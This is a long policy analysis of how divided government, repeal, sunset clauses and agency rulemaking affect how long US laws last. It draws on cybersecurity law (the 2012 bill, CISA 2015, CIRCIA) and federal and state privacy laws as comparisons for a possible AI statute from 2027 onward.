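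Both findings could be right if laws made under divided government are often revised but rarely repealed. Maltzman and Shipan count a law as changed whether Congress strengthens or weakens it. A compromise usually leaves problems unsolved, so Congress has reasons to revise it, and both parties may gain from doing so. Repeal, however, needs a majority that wants the whole law gone, including members whose own party helped write it.

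I would not put much weight on that reconciliation without a direct test, and the two studies differ in other ways too.

They cover different lists of laws and different years, and may use different thresholds for how large a change must be to count. Tracking both repeals and revisions for a single list of laws would show whether compromise leads to fewer repeals but more revisions.

The claim that bipartisan votes protect a law is weaker still. Maltzman and Shipan found that laws with narrow majorities changed sooner, but as Nyhan points out, they measured the share of all members voting yes in whichever chamber had the closer vote, regardless of party. A Senate bill that gets exactly 60 votes in 2027 will have at least four Republican supporters. In early 2001, when each party had 50 senators, the same total required at least ten votes from each party. When Nyhan asked about this, Shipan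 ran a preliminary re-analysis and found that the number of minority-party votes against a bill had no statistically significant effect on its later amendment.

Divided government also makes a law more likely to end up in court. Maltzman, Mark and colleagues (2014), in *Stepping on Congress*, studied which major laws the courts went on to interpret and how soon, and found that divided government and disagreement between the chambers both raised the odds. Judges can narrow a law considerably through interpretation without striking any of it down, and vague wording makes this easier. Negotiators who can't agree on what counts as a "serious incident" might leave the phrase undefined so that the bill can pass, which would leave the dispute to a judge.

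### What a small difference in risk does over ten years

Small differences in yearly risk add up. Suppose Congress has a 5 percent chance each year of amending one kind of law and an 8 percent chance of amending another. The first kind has a 95 percent chance of going unamended in any one year, so its chance of going unamended for ten years is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. For the second kind, the chance is 0.92 to the tenth power, or about 43 percent.

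| Years since enactment | Untouched at 5% a year | Untouched at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 5 | 77% | 66% |
| 10 | 60% | 43% |
| 20 | 36% | 19% |

These rates are invented, but they show why studies of durability need to cover long periods. After two years, the two kinds of law are hard to tell apart.

The table also shows that counting every amendment as a failure can be misleading. If half the amendments to the 5 percent laws weaken them, but only a quarter of the amendments to the 8 percent laws do, the yearly risk of a weakening amendment is 2.5 percent for the first group and 2 percent for the second. After ten years, 78 percent of the first group and 82 percent of the second would have had no weakening amendment, so the laws that Congress amends more often would have kept their strength slightly better.

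### Who repeals laws, and when

Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, a political scientist at Kansas State University, found that repeal is most likely within ten years of a law's passage and much less likely after that. By then people and companies have organized themselves around the law. An AI statute passed in 2027 would be most vulnerable until about 2037.

Even so, outright repeal is rare. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Birkhead and Ragusa (2015) counted 89 major repeals from 1877 to 2012, or about 1.3 per Congress. They then used survival analysis, a statistical method for studying how long things last, to find what made repeal more likely. Party mattered most. Congress repealed more laws when the majority party was ideologically united, and more still when that party had just returned to power after a long time in the minority.

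Party unity and a long time out of power reinforce each other in making repeal more likely. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* illustrates this with the Republican majority of 1995, which had spent decades out of power in the House. For a majority in that position, its model predicts that a one-standard-deviation rise in party unity would increase the probability of repeal by 208 percent, roughly tripling it. For a majority that had controlled both chambers for the previous decade, greater unity had no effect. Tax laws and wartime laws were the most likely to be repealed.

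By that measure, an AI law passed in 2027 faces a fairly low risk of repeal. Republicans control both chambers until January, so if they won them back in 2028, they would have been out of power for only two years and would not have the long list of grievances that the 1995 majority had. Ragusa finds that unified government by itself predicts repeal only weakly.

Repeal bills are unusually hard to pass. Ragusa and Birkhead sorted sixty years of bills into repeals, amendments, reauthorizations, spending bills and new laws, and found that repeals were the least likely to get through either chamber. A sponsor of a new law can add provisions to attract votes, while members voting on a repeal choose between the current law and whatever came before it.

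A law's funding is less secure than the duties it imposes. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked federal domestic programs and found that they were more likely to shrink or end under a Congress whose partisan makeup differed from that of the Congress that created them. For AI, this would threaten a testing office, which needs money every year, more than a duty to publish.

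### Laws that outlived their opponents

Mayhew and Yan examine three of the fiercest repeal campaigns since 1900, and the bipartisan laws did not fare better. Prohibition, which banned the sale of alcohol, had support from both parties and was enacted by constitutional amendment, the hardest way to make law in the United States. It lasted from 1920 until its repeal in 1933. Opponents had warned Congress from the start that nobody could enforce it. The Affordable Care Act, a Democratic law that Republicans opposed throughout, survived seven years of repeal attempts.

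The closest parallel to 2027 is the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted labor unions. A Republican Congress passed it over the veto of Harry Truman, a Democrat, although most House Democrats voted for it. Nine Democratic platforms between 1948 and 1980 called for repealing all or part of it, but the party never succeeded, even though it controlled the presidency and both chambers for much of that period. A section that lets states ban compulsory union fees is still in force, and 26 states had used it by 2023.

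The three cases show that a law can last for decades while one party hates it, possibly because passing anything, including a repeal, is difficult. They can't establish a general rule, particularly since Mayhew and Yan chose them for being extreme.

*Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?* (Stephenson 2013) shows with a formal model that a system with many veto points can produce less moderate laws, contrary to a common assumption. Lawmakers sometimes moderate a law so that their rivals won't bother to repeal it, and they have less reason to do this when repeal is already difficult.

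Suppose a pollution law is worth 100 to its supporters, and a concession to polluters would reduce that value to 80 but persuade the other side to leave the law alone. If opponents have a 10 percent chance of repealing the original version, it is worth 90 on average, so the supporters concede nothing. If the chance of repeal is 50 percent, the original is worth only 50, and they compromise. The model suggests that a party with a brief period of full control should pass the strongest law it can. For supporters of AI regulation, that is an argument for waiting until 2029, but only if they expect to win the presidency and enough Senate seats to pass such a law.

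The strongest evidence that passing a law itself has a lasting effect comes from state referendums. *How long do policy changes matter?* (Zach Freitas-Groff, 2023) compares policies that barely passed with policies that barely failed, using more than 800 votes since 1900. Chance largely decides votes that close, so later differences between the two groups are probably due to the result itself. A century later, just under 80 percent of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrow losers. Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points.

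Freitas-Groff found no sign that policies created their own support over time. The best-fitting explanation is that people stop paying attention after the vote, so the result stands. Policies with heavy news coverage were less persistent, as were taxes and other policies that lawmakers can easily adjust up or down. In Congress, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form.

Whether an AI law lasts could depend on its design. People tend to forget about rules like a duty to report incidents included in a defense bill, whereas a licensing system for new models would stay in the news, and its strictness would be easy to adjust. The 40-point figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from referendums, which voters approve directly, without the bargaining over text that shapes acts of Congress.

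### Sunset clauses

Negotiators often use a sunset clause when they can't agree, because it lets a doubtful senator vote for a law that will expire unless Congress renews it. The clause also forces Congress to look at the evidence again. Both are advantages for a law about a technology that few legislators understand.

Supporters of a law with an expiry date have to pass it and later renew it. Before the expiry date, opponents need 60 senators and a president's signature to repeal it. On that date, they can block renewal with only 41 senators, or with a presidential veto and enough votes to sustain it. Even a law with support in both parties can lapse this way, as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act did in September 2025.

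In Krehbiel's model of pivotal voters, an AI law at 5 on the ten-point scale is safe inside the gridlock interval until its sunset clause takes effect, when policy drops back to 0. If the 67th senator still favors 3, supporters can then win a stricter law, just under 6. If that senator has come to favor 0.5 and the president favors 1, they can get no more than 2. The effect of a sunset clause therefore depends on who holds the pivotal seats when the law expires. Renewing a law that expired in 2028 would require Trump's signature or a veto-proof majority, while one that expired in 2031 would come up for renewal under a president not yet known.

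Expiry dates can also weaken a law while it is in force. According to Maltzman's report, companies decide how much to spend on compliance partly by guessing how long a law will last. A developer that expects its testing duties to end in two years has little reason to build a permanent testing team.

Congress regularly keeps funding programs after their formal authorization expires, so a government testing office might continue past its sunset date. But a private company's legal duty ends when the statute that imposes it expires.

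Congress could instead make the duties permanent and put an expiry date only on the technical definitions, such as the amount of computing power that brings a model under the law. The definitions would stay fixed until 2029, after which an agency could update them. That would stop Trump's appointees from narrowing the definitions until the law no longer applied, but still allow later changes. Republicans would be giving the same power to an unknown successor, though, and might reasonably ask for something in return.

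### Whether frequent amendment is a defect

The effect of a law can change even if Congress never amends it, which political scientists call drift. The federal minimum wage, for example, has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and inflation has reduced what it buys. *Litigating Policy Drift* describes the court battles that follow when a law's rigid categories and thresholds no longer fit current conditions, and argues that drift results from these battles rather than happening on its own.

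An AI law would drift much faster. If it covered only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, developers might learn to build equally dangerous models with less, and the law would miss them. Cheaper computing could also push many harmless models over the line. A study that tracked amendments would count the law as durable in both cases. Freitas-Groff similarly argues that technology may make long-lived policies in general irrelevant before politicians repeal them.

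Some laws last because their language is broad. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts in restraint of trade but barely defines the phrase, and judges have been reinterpreting it ever since. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (Merrill, 2018) lists the act among statutes that have become almost impossible to amend, along with the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules. Merrill thinks polarization is making amendment even harder. A general duty on AI developers to take reasonable care could last as long as the Sherman Act has, but it would leave most decisions to judges and to whoever runs the enforcing agency.

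Divided government pushes Congress toward detailed rules, then makes those rules hard to update. For AI, the laws that Maltzman and Shipan count as unstable because Congress amends them may be better, provided that the amendments keep up with the technology and don't gut the law. That depends on whether Congress has a regular occasion to amend them. Congress could use the annual defense act to revise an AI provision every year without a separate fight for floor time, but developers who wanted weaker rules would have the same opportunity.

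## Cybersecurity law as a comparison

Congress has already tried to regulate cybersecurity, where technical risks change quickly and mostly involve privately run systems. In a 2012 debate, Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison estimated that businesses run almost 90 percent of the country's critical infrastructure, such as power grids, pipelines, banks and water systems. An attack on their computers could black out a city, and a company with weak defenses would bear only part of the losses.

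Since 2010 Congress has considered setting cybersecurity standards for companies that run critical infrastructure, protecting companies legally if they share information about attacks, and requiring critical infrastructure companies to report attacks to the government. The standards failed to pass in 2012. The legal protection became law in 2015, under divided government, and the reporting requirement became law in 2022, under unified government.

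### The standards that failed in 2012

In 2012 Democrats held the presidency and 53 Senate seats, and Republicans held the House. Barack Obama's administration had sent Congress a seven-part cybersecurity proposal the year before. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2016), the House then passed a series of separate bills, while senators worked on a single comprehensive one, the Cybersecurity Act of 2012. Its main sponsors were Joe Lieberman, an independent who sat with the Democrats, and Susan Collins, a Republican.

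The bill's security standards applied only to infrastructure whose failure could cause mass casualties, catastrophic economic loss or serious harm to national security. In the original version, government and industry would have drafted the standards together, and companies would then have had a set period to comply. Lieberman described the standards as general principles that let each company choose its own methods. A law requiring AI developers to follow a safety framework that met an agreed standard would work in much the same way.

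The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed the bill. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012), it argued that federal departments would gain too much power over how businesses protect their computers. It also argued that companies would spend money on compliance that they could have spent stopping hackers, and that the rules might be out of date as soon as officials wrote them. The Chamber added that it might include the vote in its annual scorecard of senators.

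By then the sponsors had given up their main demand, mandatory standards. Lieberman said the mandatory version was not going to get 60 votes. The revised bill made the standards voluntary and offered partial immunity from lawsuits to companies that adopted them. The Chamber wanted broader immunity and still objected to the federal council that would oversee the standards. Senior Republicans preferred their own bill, SECURE IT, which centered on information sharing and legal immunity.

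Voteview's *112th Congress > Senate > Vote 420* shows that the Senate voted 84 to 11 on 26 July 2012 to take up the Lieberman–Collins bill. The Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2012) shows that a week later only 52 senators voted to end debate on the bill itself, with 46 against. A second attempt on 14 November got 51 votes to 47, with four Republicans voting yes and five Democrats voting no. Even if those five and an absent Democrat had voted yes, the bill would have had only 57 of the 60 votes needed.

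Republicans also objected to how Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, had limited amendments. Just before the November vote, John McCain said that five amendments would probably be enough to move the bill forward, and Lieberman replied that he was sure Reid would allow five. McCain still voted no, so it is hard to know how much the procedural complaint mattered.

Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, raised a more substantial objection. The bill gave a central role to the Department of Homeland Security, which had spent nearly $500 million on a program to regulate security at chemical plants. After five years, the department had only just begun to approve security plans for the program's more than 4,000 sites. Opponents of a federal AI testing office could make a similar argument if Congress chose an agency with a poor record.

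Between the two votes, hackers erased the data on 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and disrupted the websites of several large American banks. The bill's sponsors cited both attacks as warnings. Yet only one senator changed sides, Dan Coats, an Indiana Republican who went from yes to no. (Reid's vote also changed, but he had voted against cloture in August so that he could bring the bill back.) Jay Rockefeller, one of the bill's authors, acknowledged that the United States had not yet suffered a devastating attack.

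In February 2013 Obama issued an executive order that relied on voluntary cooperation and on powers that regulators already had. Only Congress could give companies immunity from lawsuits, so businesses still had a reason to want a law. The Congressional Research Service reported that some observers expected the order to make a bill less likely.

### What passed in 2015

In December 2014, still under divided government, Obama signed five cybersecurity bills on one day. They changed the government's own programs and placed no general security duties on private companies. This fits the finding by Howell and colleagues that divided government has little effect on laws below landmark status.

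Republicans took control of the Senate the following month, so the opposition party held both chambers, as it will from January 2027. Richard Burr, a Republican, and Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, then introduced the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. It kept the part of the 2012 effort that business had wanted and left out the standards for infrastructure.

The act lets companies monitor their networks for attacks and share what they find with each other and with the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, companies that follow the act's procedures are protected from lawsuits over these activities and from antitrust liability for cooperating with competitors. The information they share is also exempt from public disclosure laws. Sharing is voluntary, but companies must remove personal information first.

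The votes were lopsided. Cooley's *Passage of Landmark Cyber Legislation Likely* (2015) gives the House totals, and the debate in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015) gives the result of the cloture vote:

| Vote in 2015 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| House, Protecting Cyber Networks Act, 22 April | 307 | 116 |
| House, National Cybersecurity Protection Advancement Act, 23 April | 355 | 63 |
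| Senate, cloture, 22 October | 83 | 14 |
| Senate, passage, 27 October | 74 | 21 |

Negotiators combined the three bills and put the result in the annual spending bill. The Senate passed that bill 65 to 33 on 18 December, and Obama signed it the same day. Those 65 votes were for the whole package, so they are weak evidence of support for the cybersecurity provisions. Morgan Lewis (2016) reported that less than a month later, members of both parties introduced a bill to repeal the act, which critics thought Congress had passed too hastily. The repeal bill did not pass.

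Large technology companies had opposed the Senate bill because they thought it did too little to protect privacy. Richard Durbin, a Democratic senator, named Apple, Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Amazon among them. They lost because the Chamber of Commerce and much of the rest of American business supported the bill. Opposition from the largest AI developers might therefore not defeat a bill that banks, insurers and other companies that rely on AI wanted.

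### How much the personnel records breach mattered

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the government's employment records, disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. They had stolen the records of about 21 million people, mostly current and former federal employees and others who had gone through background checks. Senators cited the breach often that autumn.

The breach cannot explain the early support for the legislation, because the Senate Intelligence Committee approved its bill 14 to 1 in March and the House passed both of its bills in April, before the public knew about the theft. The breach's effect on the Senate's votes in October is harder to judge. The thieves took the records from a federal agency, whereas the Senate bill was mainly about what companies could share. Still, the breach made it awkward for senators to do nothing about cybersecurity,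 and this was the bill they were considering.

A *Wall Street Journal* editorial that Feinstein put into the record credited the Republican takeover of the Senate and a run of attacks, including those on Sony, Home Depot and the personnel office. It blamed Democrats for blocking an earlier bipartisan bill and Obama for insisting on costly mandates. The *Journal* was not neutral, but the dates fit its account fairly well. The House passed information-sharing bills in 2012 and 2013, and neither got through the Democratic Senate. Once one party held both chambers, the disagreement between the House and Senate mostly disappeared. This is consistent with Binder's finding that conflict between the two chambers contributes to deadlock.

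The content of the legislation had also changed. The 2012 bill, even after its sponsors weakened it, would have had federal officials decide which infrastructure was critical and what counted as good security. The 2015 act required nothing of companies and gave them legal protection they had sought for years. The president had wanted standards but signed it because the alternative was no law.

### The ten-year sunset

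Jeff Flake, an Arizona Republican, and Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, proposed ending the act after ten years. Burr agreed to add this sunset clause without a recorded vote on the day the Senate passed the act. Lawfare attributes the clause to concern about the act's powers, which privacy advocates feared would lead to surveillance. Later inspector general reviews did not find that anyone had shared personal information in violation of the act.

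Burr and Feinstein may not have needed the concession. Five days before Burr accepted the amendment, 83 senators had voted for cloture, 23 more than necessary. The clause may have won some goodwill for the final negotiations, and it seemed easy to grant because the Senate would not have to deal with it until 2025.

The ten years ended on 30 September 2025, the last day of the government's financial year. Congress failed to pass a funding bill in time, the government shut down, and the act expired the same night. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), drawing on federal guidance, gives the dates of the two lapses:

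| Date | Status of the act |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 | Extended to 30 January 2026 in the bill that ended the shutdown |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 2026 | Extended to 30 September 2026 in a spending law |
| September 2026 | Extended to 11 December 2026 in a stopgap funding bill |

Brown reports in *Congress reauthorizes CISA 2015 through September but then what* that the February extension also applied retroactively from the original expiry date. Companies that had kept sharing during the gaps therefore got their protection back, though they could not have known at the time that they would.

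Hardly anyone in Congress was trying to end the act. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously to renew it through 2035, and senators from both parties sponsored a ten-year extension without other changes. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that the obstacle was Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Paul says he would support a long-term renewal if it banned federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

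Here a senator who could accept the law used its expiry to demand something else, whereas the usual worry about a sunset clause is that a law's opponents will wait for it to expire. Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers throughout, so unified government did not prevent the lapses. An AI law with an expiry date could be as vulnerable to one committee chair with an unrelated grievance as to a hostile president.

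The lapses seem to have done limited harm so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share information about attacks, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organizations from starting. A voluntary program can survive a gap in the law because companies that already find it useful have reason to continue. They would not have that reason to keep meeting a requirement they would rather avoid.

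*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in early November that banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to extend the threat-sharing law through 2035 in the annual defense bill. The House version includes an extension. If negotiators drop it and Congress passes no other extension, the law will lapse for a third time after 11 December.

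A draft AI bill that members of both parties released in June 2026 would also renew the act through fiscal year 2035, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the renewal alongside new duties for frontier developers and a study of government pressure on AI companies over speech, which is close to Paul's demand. Including a renewal that business groups want could attract votes to the AI provisions, but it would also make a fairly uncontroversial renewal wait for agreement on a much harder subject, as Paul's amendment already has.

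Paul will lose his chairmanship in January, when Democrats take over the Senate's committees. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat and the sponsor of two renewal bills, is retiring. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the next most senior, supports the ten-year extension. Renewal should get easier, though Paul will still be able to slow a bill down as an individual senator.

### The reporting law of 2022

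The 2015 act left the government dependent on what companies chose to tell it. The act's automated system for exchanging warnings mostly distributes information from federal agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service, although companies can contribute too.

Two attacks exposed the weakness of that arrangement. In December 2020, a private security company discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software updates and used it to break into the networks of several federal agencies. In May 2021, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers emptied filling stations across the Southeast. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The acting head of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told senators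 that Colonial had not contacted the agency directly.

Congress still took ten months to respond. Supporters tried to put a reporting requirement in the defense act in late 2021, but negotiators left it out. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, members feared Russian attacks on American networks. The Senate passed a reporting bill without a recorded vote on 1 March, and Congress then included the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in a spending law that President Biden signed on 15 March. The Senate passed the spending law 68 to 31.

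Under the act, companies in critical sectors must report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. An AI incident-reporting law might set very similar deadlines. The act's history since it passed may be a more important parallel.

No company has yet had to file a report under CIRCIA, because the duty does not begin until the cybersecurity agency's rule takes effect. Congress left the agency to define which companies and incidents the act covers, and gave it two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. The agency published a proposal in April 2024 and missed the final deadline in October 2025. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there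 on 10 November. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to the cybersecurity agency.

The rule was delayed partly because many companies that commented on the proposal wanted it to cover fewer organizations and fit better with other federal reporting rules. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) also cites a shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security. In September, White House national cyber director Sean Cairncross said officials had focused heavily on fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). That may produce a better rule, but the act has had no direct effect on companies for more than four and a half years.

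CIRCIA has been durable in the sense that Congress has not amended or repealed it, but it has barely begun to have its intended effect. The 2015 act has done more, even though it has expired twice.

CIRCIA also illustrates Epstein and O'Halloran's work on how much discretion Congress gives agencies. A Democratic Congress trusted a Democratic administration to settle the details, and a Republican administration inherited the job. Democrats writing an AI law in 2027 would know that Trump's appointees would write the rules. They could define the main terms themselves and have the reporting duty begin on a fixed date, whether or not an agency had issued a rule by then. Officials could still decline to enforce the duty, but they could not delay it by leaving a rule unfinished.

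### What party control explains

The two laws suggest that divided government produces voluntary measures for technical risks and unified government produces mandatory ones, but they also followed different kinds of incidents. The theft of personnel records harmed millions of people in a way that most of them never noticed, while the Colonial shutdown left drivers without gasoline. An incident like the shutdown would probably have created more demand for binding rules whichever party was in charge.

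The pattern is less clear when failed bills are included. In March and June 2010, when Democrats controlled Congress and the White House and had 59 Senate seats, Senate committees approved two cybersecurity bills, one unanimously and the other by voice vote, but neither became law.

| Period | Party control | Major incident in the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Unified | None that disrupted daily life | No law |
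| 2012 | Divided | None that disrupted daily life | Standards bill failed |
| 2015 | Divided | Theft of federal personnel records | Voluntary sharing |
| 2022 | Unified | SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline | Mandatory reporting |

In these four cases, a major incident predicts whether a law passed, and party control does not. Of the two laws that passed, the mandatory one came under unified government and the voluntary one under divided government, but the mandatory law also came later and followed a more severe incident. By 2022 Congress had also seen about six years of voluntary sharing and decided that the government needed a fuller picture of attacks. A case such as a mandatory law passed under divided government after a serious attack would help separate these explanations, but there is none in cybersecurity.

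The Senate seat counts are another reason to doubt that unified government was decisive. Democrats had 53 seats when the 2012 bill failed and only 50 when CIRCIA passed in 2022. They needed at least ten Republican votes for cloture in 2022, and at least 18 Republicans voted for the spending law that contained CIRCIA. Republican senators had become willing to accept a mandatory duty, and that mattered more than which party controlled the House.

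CIRCIA was also weaker than the 2012 Lieberman-Collins proposal. It requires companies to report attacks but sets no standards for preventing them, and Congress has never passed general security standards like those in the original proposal. The pipeline industry did get binding rules, but from the Transportation Security Administration. Within three weeks of the Colonial attack, the agency used its existing powers to order operators to report incidents. By this precedent, a bipartisan Senate coalition could pass an AI reporting duty after a serious incident, but mandatory safety standards look much harder to pass.

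In 2015, Obama wanted more regulation than the Republican Congress did, so Congress could pass a weak bill and expect him to sign it. In 2027, the majority in Congress will probably want more regulation than the president does, and it will also need Republican votes in the Senate. The closest AI equivalent of the 2015 act would let developers share information about stolen models, dangerous capabilities and ways around safeguards without risking an antitrust case. Trump might well sign that, since it would impose no duties on companies.

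Such a law would not provide oversight of frontier AI. Companies wanted the 2015 act largely because it protected them from lawsuits. If AI developers asked for similar immunity and Congress granted it broadly, the law could also weaken the threat of lawsuits, one of the few pressures on developers that does not depend on the president.

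## Privacy law as a comparison

Congress has passed a series of narrow privacy statutes, each protecting one kind of personal information, such as medical records or video rentals. It has never passed a general law on how companies may collect and use personal data, although members of both parties have tried for years. Instead, 23 states now have general privacy laws of their own. Privacy therefore shows how two of the three possible routes to AI rules, a federal statute and state law, have worked in one field.

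### Five federal laws

The main federal privacy statutes date from 1974 to 1998, and all of them are still in force.

| Law | President and Congress | What prompted it | Condition in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act, 1974 | Ford (R); both chambers Democratic | Watergate and the growth of federal computer databases | Weakened by disputes over data sharing between agencies |
| Electronic Communications Privacy Act, 1986 | Reagan (R); Republican Senate, Democratic House | Email and mobile phones, which an older wiretap law did not cover | Still has 1986 rules for old email |
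| Video Privacy Protection Act, 1988 | Reagan (R); both chambers Democratic | A newspaper's list of a Supreme Court nominee's rentals | Now applies to streaming |
| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), 1996 | Clinton (D); both chambers Republican | Workers who lost insurance when they changed jobs | Rules cover doctors and insurers but not most health apps |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, 1998 | Clinton (D); both chambers Republican | Regulators' findings about children's websites | Regulators updated its rules in 2013 and 2025 |

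The Privacy Act limits how federal agencies share their records on individuals. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of electronic messages and government access to them. The Video Privacy Protection Act forbids companies to reveal what a customer rented or watched unless the customer consents. HIPAA mainly concerned insurance, but it also led to rules on sharing patients' medical information. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect data from a child under 13.

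All five laws passed under divided government, but so did most laws of the time. Government was divided in 24 of the 30 years from 1970 to 1999. Seven other federal privacy laws from those years (on credit reports, student records, bank records, cable television, unwanted phone calls, driver's license records and financial companies) bring the total to twelve. Unified governments passed two of the twelve, the bank records law of 1978 and the driver's license law of 1994. That is 17 percent of the laws in 20 percent of the years. Party control seems to have made no difference to whether narrow privacy laws passed, much as Howell and colleagues found for laws below landmark status.

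### Why Congress could pass narrow laws

In March 2024 the House voted 414 to 0 for a bill to stop data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, from selling Americans' sensitive data to buyers controlled by China, Russia and other adversaries. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, wrote the bill as the two senior members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Congress enacted it in April as part of the foreign aid package that also contained the TikTok law. That spring McMorris Rodgers also co-wrote a general privacy bill, which never reached the House floor. Party control and the committee were the same for both bills, so the data broker bill's narrower scope probably explains much of why it became law and the general bill did not.

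A ban on selling personal data to foreign adversaries costs a few data brokers some business, while a general privacy law affects every company that keeps a list of its customers, and many of them will hire lobbyists. Members of Congress could also easily imagine the harm that some of the narrow laws addressed. When a Washington newspaper published Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork's video rentals in 1987, members who rented videos could see that the same thing might happen to them.

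Narrow scope also made it easier to settle whether federal law would displace state law. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2022), which enforces the state's general privacy law, lists HIPAA, the video act and three other federal privacy laws that let states add stronger protections. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?*, an essay in favor of a general federal law, argues that most such laws cover a single sector and that the broadest of them, the 1970 credit reporting act, does preempt state law. Both accounts are partly right about the credit act, which preempts state law on some subjects but not others. In 1996 Congress barred states from regulating several credit reporting subjects until 2004, and it made the bar permanent shortly before it was due to expire. This precedent may be relevant to states offered temporary preemption of their AI laws.

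Congress was also flexible about private lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Protection Law* reports that people can sue under the video act but no federal agency enforces it, while HIPAA leaves enforcement entirely to the government. The credit reporting act allows both, with damages of $100 to $1,000 for a willful violation even if the victim cannot prove a loss. In 1988 the risk of lawsuits fell mostly on video stores, but plaintiffs have since used the video act against streaming services and websites that show video clips. Companies now have good reason to scrutinize any right to sue, even one that seems narrow when Congress passes it.

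In HIPAA, Congress gave itself until August 1999 to pass a medical privacy law and directed the Department of Health and Human Services to write rules if it missed the deadline. Congress did not pass a law in time, and the Clinton administration issued the rules in December 2000. George W. Bush's administration revised the rules but kept them.

In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission wrote privacy rules for internet providers using its powers under an older communications law. In 2017 a Republican Congress repealed the rules under a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and the commission may not issue substantially similar ones without a new law. One difference between the two cases is that Congress had not specifically told the commission to write its rules, but the industries and the politics differed as well.

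An AI law could work the same way. Congress might give itself until mid-2029 to set testing standards, and direct an agency to write them if it missed the deadline. Like freezing the technical definitions until 2029, this would keep Trump's appointees from shaping the rules, but developers would have no duty to test in the meantime.

The narrow laws have lasted, but some are badly out of date. The 1986 act lets officials demand emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, because Congress assumed that people who left messages on a server that long had abandoned them. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Court rulings and Justice Department policy have since made most of the changes the bill would have made.

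The Privacy Act has a different problem because the government it restricts also carries it out. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team that Trump created, gained access to personal records at several agencies. Unions sued under the act, and the Supreme Court let the team use Social Security data while one case continued. On 3 December 2026, April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, introduced a bill to let Americans hold the administration accountable for misusing their data, as her office announced in *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026). The bill would need Trump's signature, although it is aimed at his own administration.

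### From breach notices to general privacy laws

In April 2002 hackers broke into a California database that held payroll records for about 265,000 state employees, who learned of it only weeks later. That September the state passed the first law requiring organizations to tell people when someone has stolen their data. It took effect in July 2003.

Other states took little notice until February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate customers. It first notified about 35,000 people in California, the only state where the law clearly required it, and then another 110,000 or so after protests from elsewhere. Legislators in other states saw that companies might not notify their constituents unless the law required it, and most states had passed a notification law by the end of the decade. Alabama was the last to do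 so, in March 2018.

Few organizations wanted to defend a right to keep data thefts secret, and a notice costs little compared with the theft itself. An incident-reporting duty for AI developers has some of these advantages, but no obvious group of people would realize that they had not received a report.

General privacy laws were harder to pass. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, paid for a campaign to put a privacy law on California's 2018 ballot, and it collected more than enough signatures. The state legislature can't easily amend laws that voters pass, so technology companies and legislators both preferred an ordinary statute. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw his initiative if the legislature passed a similar bill by the 28 June deadline. The legislature passed one unanimously after about a week, and the governor signed it the same day.

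The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people see and delete the data that companies hold on them and stop its sale. In 2020 Mactaggart went back to the voters with Proposition 24, which strengthened the act and created the California Privacy Protection Agency. The proposition allows legislators to amend the law only in ways that further its purpose. This makes the law hard to weaken in the state legislature, so its opponents have more reason to turn to Congress.

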